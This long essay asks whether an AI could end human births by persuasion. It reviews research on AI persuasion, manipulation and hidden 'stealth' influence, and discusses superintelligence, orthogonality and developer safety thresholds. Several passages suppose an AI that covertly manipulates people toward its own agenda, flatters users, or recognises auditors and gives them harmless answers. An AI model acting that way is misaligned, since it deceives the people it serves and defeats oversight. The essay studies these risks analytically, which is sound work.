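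Even a completely voluntary extinction would probably involve suffering, which all three families count. The last generation would grow old with no younger people to care for them or keep the hospitals open. Torres also discusses a psychological cost, which is that people could no longer console each other by saying that it's not the end of the world. Benatar suggests that creating some new people might be justified to reduce the suffering by letting the population shrink gradually. A superintelligence with good robots could care for the old and run the hospitals, but it might not be able to do much about the despair.

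Someone who is unsure which family is right has to consider the less plausible ones too. Anyone who gives further-loss views even a modest probability has a strong reason to avoid extinction, because the future is so valuable on those views. A pro-extinctionist could use the same reasoning to argue for extinction, by pointing to all the suffering that those 500 trillion people might endure. But extinction can't be undone, which is a reason to favour the argument against it.

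### Could the AI be right and everyone else wrong?

Torres's three families are all views that some humans hold. An AI might instead act on a moral truth that humans reject. Müller and Cannon think a superintelligence could reason about ethics far better than people can, so it would give up a goal such as turning everything into paperclips once it saw how wrong that was. They use this to argue against the usual case for fearing AI.

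The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the AI would need a standard for comparing its old goal with a new one, and its only standard is the old goal. A machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go might fully understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments without this changing its goal. It would change its goal on moral grounds only if moral facts exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them is compelled to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that all of them are true.

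If they do hold, superintelligence might still be dangerous for humanity. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is not human brains. Such an AI would be aligned by the good-outcomes standard, but about as misaligned as an AI could be by most people's preferences.

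Extrapolated volition falls in between. Yudkowsky expects the extrapolation to find any moral argument so compelling that every open-minded human would have to accept it. An AI that was right about births could therefore meet his standard, as long as people would come to agree. The standards differ only if there is a moral truth that people would reject even when fully informed. This problem doesn't arise for Metzinger's AI, because it works from values people already hold.

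An AI that argued for an end to births might have found the moral truth, or it might be pursuing a climate goal and using moral arguments because they persuade people. If moral knowledge doesn't compel action, the AI might even know the truth and argue for the opposite. People couldn't tell which of these was the case from how convincing its arguments were.

Gloor's question of whether to veto antinatalism in advance is difficult for the same reason. In a thought experiment on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build an AI to follow their extrapolated volition. If they checked its plans first, they might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and cancel the project, but if they didn't check, a programming error could destroy them. One suggestion is to let a single person inspect the plan and only approve or reject it. This limits the temptation to rewrite the plan, but it leaves the whole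 decision to someone who may have the same blind spots as everyone else.

In response to the pleasure example, Bostrom proposed a compromise that would devote almost all of the accessible universe to maximising pleasure but keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals. A comparable compromise on births would forbid the AI to keep trying to persuade couples who had heard its case and still wanted children.

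## How far AI changes minds in a conversation

All of this assumes that an AI can change people's minds. Researchers have tested existing models in tens of thousands of conversations, most of them short, typed and about politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI about as persuasive as people on average. Newer models are more persuasive, particularly in live conversation.

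### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, is the largest study of how far AI changes minds in a conversation. Its 76,977 participants, all UK adults, talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o raised participants' final ratings by about 9 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, while only reading a 200-word message it had written raised them by 6.1 points.

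The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same method, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
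| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Believers in superpersuasion expect an AI that simulates its listener and tries out arguments in advance. The method of picking replies is a simple version of this. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This helped the weaker models noticeably but hardly helped the best ones, perhaps because the best models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

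Making models larger also seems unlikely to produce superpersuasion on its own. By the study's estimate, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the best ones then available would add about 3 points to a baseline shift of 10.6. If the same trend continued, an average shift of 50 points would take about 25 further tenfold increases in computing power, which nobody could supply. A superintelligence might differ from these models in more than size, so the trend can't show what it would do.

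The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A model told to invent information became no more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. An AI that combined all the best methods would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

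An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warns against applying these results directly to other countries, since all the participants lived in the UK. This limitation matters more for a claim about all of humanity than for one about British elections.

### AI against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades better than the best human advocates. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people whom the AI or human advocates tried to persuade did not know which they were talking to. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes.

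The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and most groups had time to prepare. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten proposals.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
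| 19 professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. They were more persuasive than the humans on all ten proposals, and no individual human did better than the AI average. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human. So the third step of the argument no longer depends on AI catching up with human advocates, at least in writing. But the AI still failed to win over about half of the people who had opposed a proposal, even though changing their minds required no sacrifice.

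During the coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50 per cent more factual claims, but their improvement of one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to about the same length and speed as a debater. It normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write, and word for word it may be no more convincing than a very good debater. This gives some support to sceptics who doubt that greater intelligence makes arguments irresistible, but in practice anyone using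 an AI to persuade people would have little reason to limit it this way.

Speech would slow it down, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. Little is known about how well AI persuades people aloud. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked with a model about the merits of feminism. The model argued for one side or the other, or had no instructions to take a side. Opinions moved in favour of feminism even when it had no such instructions. A model can evidently influence people without being told to, which is how the companion that never argues against having children would have to work.

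The human persuaders in the experiments also lacked some of their usual advantages. They couldn't paste in prepared answers, and they didn't know the people they were trying to convince. A sister or a priest may have more influence than any debater over whether someone has a child. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, and that its persuasive ability is surprisingly hard to measure.

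### Donations and campaign advertisements

In the fourth experiment, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and human canvassers tried to persuade participants to donate to Save the Children from their £1 bonuses. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Participants gave 6.6 pence more than a control group after talking with a canvasser, and 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI.

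This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say. But giving away part of a small bonus is a much smaller decision than forgoing a family, and participants had only just received the money, so some may hardly have regarded it as theirs.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with political advertising, a form of persuasion people ordinarily meet, in two experiments with 19,145 people. Conversations with AI added 20.3 percentage points to the share who thought illegal immigrants in the United States should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and a campaign video added 13.5. AI arguing against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points. The researchers estimated a video's effect at 5.9 points using data from an earlier study, because a technical fault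 had replaced their own video with a blank page.

The chatbots' lead over the videos may come partly from having people's attention for longer. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds fits perhaps 75 to 150 spoken words. A campaign can't easily get voters to watch ten minutes of advertising, but many people already choose to spend that long with a chatbot.

### More claims, more persuasion

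Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades better mainly because it gives people more information. They counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37, and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

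With only 13 groups, this is a strong pattern but not proof of a cause. It also doesn't show why claims help. Each claim might persuade a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing them.

The third possibility fits another of their results. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and people who had heard more false claims were barely more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. This counts against Mercier's theory that people filter out unreliable information. The vigilance he describes might work better when the stakes are higher, but these participants were poor at telling true from false even in a study about it.

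People may also be less critical because they are talking to a machine. In the experiments in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person had written them. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and so it persuaded them more. The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, which few people feel strongly about. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people who read a short general warning before the conversation were harder to persuade.

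Chen and colleagues cast some doubt on the importance of information. They gave their models the instruction that had worked best in the Science study, which was to use facts and evidence. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive and GPT much less so, with no overall benefit. They also rated 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Quoting sources and numbers had almost no connection with how persuasive a conversation was. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest connection.

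These findings don't necessarily conflict, because one team compared group averages and the other compared individual conversations. If an AI produces more evidence when someone resists, the most stubborn people will hear the most facts, and facts will look useless even if they help. Chen and colleagues warn that tactics may depend on how receptive a person is.

If AI persuades mainly by giving people information, it might be less effective at changing minds about having children than about policy. Someone who has barely thought about college fees can learn a lot from 37 claims. But a woman who has wanted a child since she was 15 has probably heard most of the arguments, and her wish may not rest on facts at all. An AI would have more to tell people who are hesitating over the cost or the medical risks.

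### Persuading people of false beliefs

An AI that wanted to end births might have to argue for a false claim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested how well a model does this. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as one about the assassination of President Kennedy. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it.

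The first of three experiments used a version of the model without its safeguards. It raised belief in a conspiracy by 13.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 when arguing for it, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The version with safeguards did about as well in both directions. People also trusted AI more, and rated its arguments more highly, after it had argued for a conspiracy than against one.

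The earlier calculation about a woman who hears that having children is wrong depended on how much more often an AI convinces people of true claims than of false ones. These results suggest that the two rates are close for a model with no constraint against lying. Her being convinced would then be very weak evidence that the claim is true.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points when arguing against the theory, but now raised it by only 4.8 when arguing for it. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't really do so, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Even so, it could mislead people with true statements by leaving out the context, as does the AI that tells couples only about pain, regret and money worries.

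The average shifts don't show how many people moved a long way. Arguing for a conspiracy made many people a little more inclined to believe it, and moved 8 per cent of them by 40 points or more. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government controls behaviour with chemical trails from aircraft. When the argument was against a conspiracy, 16 per cent moved by at least 40 points.

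The new beliefs were easy to undo. The researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them, and had a second AI correct the first one's false claims. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. If an AI invented a virus to frighten couples out of having children, a correction might work just as well, provided someone discovered the deception and people believed the correction. In the experiment, the correction came immediately, and the researchers already knew which claims were false. All the participants had also been unsure at the start, so the study can't show how people with firm beliefs would respond.

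### How much is left months later

Most of the shift in political opinions fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, asking their participants for their views again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the fundraising experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

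Some effects last better. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that the effect persisted two months later. In one experiment in Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least a month. The conspiracy result may have lasted because people who drop a false belief might never hear the case for it again, while people who change their minds about immigration keep hearing the other side. People persuaded against having children would be in the second position, since they would keep meeting happy parents and might still want children themselves.

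A change of mind can also have permanent results if a person acts on it before it fades. A man who has a vasectomy the week after talking to an AI may regret it when the effect wears off.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what repeated conversations could do. If an effect of 12.9 points falls to 1.9 in ten months at a steady rate, it loses about 17 per cent a month. Suppose someone had such a conversation every month. If each one added another 12.9 points, the total would level off at

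12.9 / (1 − 0.83) ≈ 76

points, enough to turn most opponents into supporters. If each conversation only restored the original shift, the total would never rise above 12.9. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The nearest test so far points towards the smaller figure: *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports little effect from repeated hidden persuasion, although a single open conversation moved opinions on a universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations.

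### Loosely held opinions and deeper values

Most of these experiments concern subjects on which people have an opinion but little at stake. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that this affects the results. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, and some with more extreme views held more firmly to them when the chatbot disagreed.

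Other studies find the largest shifts among opponents, which seems to contradict this. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes research in which a chatbot was more effective with people who initially opposed its candidate than with the candidate's supporters. But opponents have more room to move, and a person can oppose something, such as a higher minimum wage, without caring much about it.

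The best evidence that AI can change people's moral values comes from a very small study. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to raise ratings below the midpoint and lower those above it. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later, both had moved slightly further in those directions. Participants rated this chatbot as no more convincing than one that had talked to them about something else.

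In every case the chatbot moved people's ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people give them a second time, which could explain some of the change. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out. Their comparison group is not much help in checking, because its average was already near the middle, so high ratings that fell and low ones that rose would have cancelled out. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers also changed much less consistently. Someone who has become a little stricter about nepotism has not necessarily changed what they care about, and to end births by persuasion, an AI would need to bring about a change in values that lasted for decades.

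### No experiment on having children

No published experiment appears to have measured whether talking with an AI changes anyone's intention to have children. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) asks models related questions, such as whether to agree to have a child under pressure from a partner, but it examines the models' answers and not what people do with them.

The most similar AI experiment on a personal habit is *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (2025), in which 101 people talked with ChatGPT about eating meat. Afterwards they felt less committed to eating meat and were less inclined to call it natural or necessary, but they still thought it was normal and nice. If parenthood is similar, an AI might weaken people's reasons for having children but leave their wish to have them largely intact.

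Experiments without AI show that what people read can affect their plans for children. *Narratives of the Future Affect Fertility* studied 837 couples in Florence and Oslo and found that stories about the economic future influenced whether they intended to have children. *Flexible Working Arrangements and Fertility Intentions* describes a survey in Singapore in which about 34 per cent of the control group said they would definitely or probably not have a child in the next five years, compared with between 17 and 24 per cent in the groups that considered scenarios with flexible working.

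That is a large difference for a short scenario, and it suggests that such plans can change. But the scenario offered people better working conditions, which would make raising a child easier. An AI arguing against births would ask people to give something up and offer them only arguments. The Singapore answers were also immediate reactions to an imaginary situation, and a comparable shift in political opinions mostly faded within a year.

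## From conversation to costly action and everyday use

A couple who tell researchers, after talking with an AI, that they no longer want children may change their minds the next day, or they may still agree with the AI and have a child anyway. They also heard its argument only because someone paid them to listen. To end births, an AI would have to reach people in their everyday lives and get them to act on what it said.

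### From opinion to action

The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that an AI can persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, an overlapping team (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked for a little more and tried to get 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. An AI model talked with each person for about seven minutes about a cause such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of mother pigs, while a comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the campaign.

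The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects, but signing a petition takes a minute. The effect was weaker on the only task that required some effort. Participants could click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the campaign, and those who had talked with the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks than the others. Without the petition on child poverty, that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

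The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the second's eight persuasion strategies, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. So few data points can't rule out a connection. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Even so, telling the model to use facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when, where and how they would sign increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies increased it by 23.7.

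Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only opinions. If these results are typical, a new model could be much better than the last one at changing people's opinions without being any better at changing their behavior.

Signing rose mainly among people who already supported the petition, whereas opinions moved mainly among people who didn't. Political scientists call this the difference between mobilising voters and persuading them. If parenthood works the same way, an AI would have most success with people already inclined not to have children, such as a couple who have leaned against it for years and then book a vasectomy. A woman who has always wanted a family might accept several of the AI's points and still have children. An AI could therefore lower the birth rate by mobilising reluctant couples, but it couldn't end births without also stopping people like her.

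People may also change what they do without changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk with an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts stayed about the same. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that people may know what is coming without knowing what to do about it. A couple worried about the cost of a child could be in the same position, and an AI might sway their decision just by advising them to wait.

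### Decisions about one's own children

The experiments closest to the claim about births concern vaccination, which is also a lasting decision parents make about a child. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 930 parents whose children, as far as they knew, had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cancer. On average, the parents rated their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 28 on a scale from 0 to 100.

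About two weeks later, the researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One saw no message, and one read official health information for at least three minutes. The other two talked with GPT-4o for at least three minutes, after the researchers had given it each parent's main reason for hesitating. GPT-4o wrote in its usual style for one of these groups and kept its replies short and conversational for the other.

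Immediately afterwards, the normal chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by 10.3 points compared with no message, the conversational one by 7.1, and the official information by about 12. After 45 days, the official information still had an effect of 7.4 points, while neither chatbot had a detectable effect. None of the interventions increased how many parents reported vaccinating their child, how much they donated to an immunisation charity, or how often they clicked a link to book an appointment.

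Sehgal, Rai and colleagues later reported the same trial in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (JAMA Network Open, 2026). They put the number of parents who entered it at 1,297 and again found no increase in vaccination.

The trial probably understates what an AI could do. It used a model from 2024, and newer ones persuade better. The comparison may also have overstated the effect of the official information. The first author notes in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) that it isn't clear all hesitant parents would choose to spend three minutes on a government web page. Alison Buttenheim, one of the researchers, says "It takes a lot to convert intention into action." Some parents may have needed more than 45 days to act, or may have lacked the time, money or access to a doctor.

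A chatbot in China led more parents to arrange HPV vaccination for their daughters. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,671 parents of girls in middle school. Parents in half of the school classes, chosen at random, got two weeks of access to a chatbot about the vaccine, with a reminder every four days. In those classes, 7.1 per cent of parents booked or obtained the vaccine, against 1.8 per cent in the others. Most of these parents had only booked. By the end, 17 of 1,294 girls in the chatbot group had received a dose, compared with one of 1,377 in the other group.

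The chatbot did not measurably change parents' willingness to vaccinate. Nearly three quarters of them had been willing from the start, unlike the parents in the Penn trial, so the chatbot may have mobilised people who already agreed, as the AI did with the petitions. It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to AI. The comparison group received no new material, so a good leaflet might have worked too, and Hou and colleagues admit that the reminders alone may have kept the vaccine in parents' minds.

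The gap between intention and action could sometimes help an AI that opposed births. A parent who decides on a vaccine has to make an appointment and keep it, but a couple who already use contraception need only carry on. Couples who don't use it would have to start, and the AI would then have the same difficulty as the health service in getting people to act on a decision. Decisions against having children are also easier to reverse, because a child stays vaccinated if the parent later has doubts, while a couple can change their minds in any month for years.

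### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, comes much closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People used it for four weeks for things like planning trips, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then split 3,160 of them into three groups:

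- 1,422 people got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to bring this up at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.
- 1,106 people went on using the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

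After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, opinion shifted by 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and 21 with the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the hidden effect was growing.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla chose basic income, expecting opinions on it to change easily and the subject to come up often, since conversations about jobs, taxes or automation can all lead to it. But after five weeks, only a third of the first group had come across it. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and some suggested questions about money to the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60 per cent of the group, in about 3.4 per cent of their conversations.

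Exposure was therefore a serious bottleneck, but it explains only part of the weak result. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, the average shift among them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations. Reaching everyone in the same way would have doubled the overall effect and still left it at a fifth of what one open conversation achieved.

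| Type of persuasion | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Hidden mentions of basic income, whole group | 0.034 |
| Hidden mentions of basic income, people who heard them | 0.068 |
| Hidden slant in an assigned conversation about social media | 0.168 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

The figure for social media comes from a test during the first four weeks. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly favoured it with some users and gave others a balanced view. Three weeks later, more than half of the effect remained. An AI can evidently influence people without telling them, provided the conversation is about the subject on which it wants to change their opinions. Passing remarks have much less effect. In the main experiment, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income when it raised the subject, compared with 212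 in the open conversation. The users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard its arguments 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

People in the first group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the study. All participants had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive content, so they may have been more alert to it than ordinary users.

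Tadepalli argues that persuasive AI has had no visible effect on the world so far, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than success in experiments. The absence of visible effects is only weak evidence against small effects, since few people would notice a shift of 1 percentage point in an election. It is stronger evidence against the idea that existing AI can transform what large populations want.

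### What a superintelligence could change

Some of the chatbot's difficulties had little to do with its intelligence. It could speak only when someone opened the app, and it had only eight weeks. A superintelligence that also ran people's search engines, news and entertainment could put a subject in front of them at any time, as the researchers did with their news story. It would also have more time. Just before the researchers stepped in, the chatbot was reaching about 32 new people a week. At that rate it would have reached all 1,422 in under a year, though the pace would presumably have slowed as only the least interested remained.

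Having children may also come up more readily than basic income, because it affects housing, work, health and relationships, and people might even ask for advice about it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. A woman who asks an AI whether she should have a child has started a long, focused conversation about it without anyone having to pay or trick her. This is probably the easiest way for an AI to reach people who are undecided. At present the AI might well tell her what she hopes to hear, since *Tailored to you* also reports that AI advice is more sycophantic than human advice, but an AI with its own agenda would have no reason to flatter her wish for a child.

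Intelligence is less help in keeping people from walking away. Someone who feels lectured can close the app or switch to a competitor, unless one AI has taken over the whole market. Arguing more forcefully makes an AI more persuasive, but it also makes the persuasion easier to notice. Even hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the AI says, so auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers. A superintelligence might recognise the auditors and give them harmless replies, but it would have more trouble hiding the persuasion from someone who examined a large sample of real conversations.

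The AI in Metzinger's scenario could argue openly and get the larger effect, because people already accept it as an authority. The experiment is only weak evidence of how much trust would add. Hidden persuasion moved people who trusted the platform by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, though that difference could easily be due to chance. But an open campaign would let everyone know what the AI wanted, and opponents could organise against it.

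Giving an AI better access to people would do little to close the gap between opinion and action. An AI that ran clinics could make contraception free and easy to get, which would help people who had already decided against children but wouldn't weaken anyone else's wish to have them.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

An AI might turn to manipulation if honest arguments failed. In nine experiments in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulation made Google's Gemini 3 Pro more effective. Participants had to form a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked with Gemini, which was secretly promoting one side. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, with about half of the people it talked to. With the others, it had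 the same goal, but they told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

In the conversations about policy, the researchers found manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it only had a goal. But the extra manipulation didn't make it more persuasive on policy. It helped somewhat with investments, where it strengthened people's existing preferences, and with supplements, where it reversed more of them.

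Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and a model may use guilt because someone is already resisting. Still, the results suggest that an AI wouldn't necessarily gain much by frightening couples. But a choice between invented supplements can't show how fear would affect a woman worried about the health of a future child.

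The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another. Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to put money behind their choices on health and policy, although their beliefs had strengthened less, so the effect on action again differed from the effect on opinion. An AI that had to persuade nearly everyone on Earth would need methods that worked in very different societies, and most large experiments have taken place in only two countries.

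### Where developers draw the line

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation because it treats the ability to manipulate as a possible danger in its own right. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added this ability to the capabilities for which the company has set a critical level, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Before releasing the model, the company has to review the evidence that it has made the risk manageable. In April 2026, the company added lower levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks earlier.

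King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the threshold as exploratory and warns that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company is still working out how to ethically test an AI's influence on deeply held personal beliefs. For many people, the wish for a family is tied to such beliefs, so the tests don't yet cover the beliefs an AI would have to change to persuade them to stop having children.

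The manipulation threshold would apply to an extinctionist who used a powerful model to frighten couples out of having children. Russell's climate system fits less well, because nobody would be misusing it. The framework deals separately with AI that might interfere with people's ability to direct it or shut it down, but a system could discourage births for years without interfering with either. An honest antinatalist AI such as Metzinger's might not meet the manipulation threshold, because it would give people reasons it believed to be good.

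Akbulut and colleagues report that other developers, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, have referred to manipulation or related ideas in public documents, but such references need not oblige a company to hold a model back. The European Union's AI Act goes further and bans some manipulative practices, including subliminal techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If an AI had manipulated a couple into giving up the idea of having children and they were content with their lives, a court would have to decide whether they had suffered significant harm.

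## What has changed how many children people have

The experiments on AI persuasion ended too soon to measure any effect on how many children participants had. Older media provide better evidence because researchers can compare births in places that did and didn't receive a broadcast. A message can lower the number of children people want, change when they have them, or help them avoid unwanted births. Only a fall in the number wanted could lead to extinction. A teenager who waits until she is 25 may still have three children, and a woman who gets the contraception she wants can still have as many children as she planned.

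### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no policy of limiting births and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. During those decades the television network Rede Globo spread across the country, and most Brazilians watched its evening soap operas. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, coded the plots of 115 of these soap operas. Among the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one.

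Globo reached different areas in different years, so the researchers could compare births in each area before and after the signal arrived. The comparison would be misleading if Globo had gone first to places where births were already falling faster. That seems unlikely, because governments granted broadcasting licences largely as political favours, and births fell only after the signal arrived.

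According to the published version of the study, which Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes, the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had about the same effect. A woman who lived with the signal for all 35 years from 15 to 49 would have had

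35 × 0.005 ≈ 0.18

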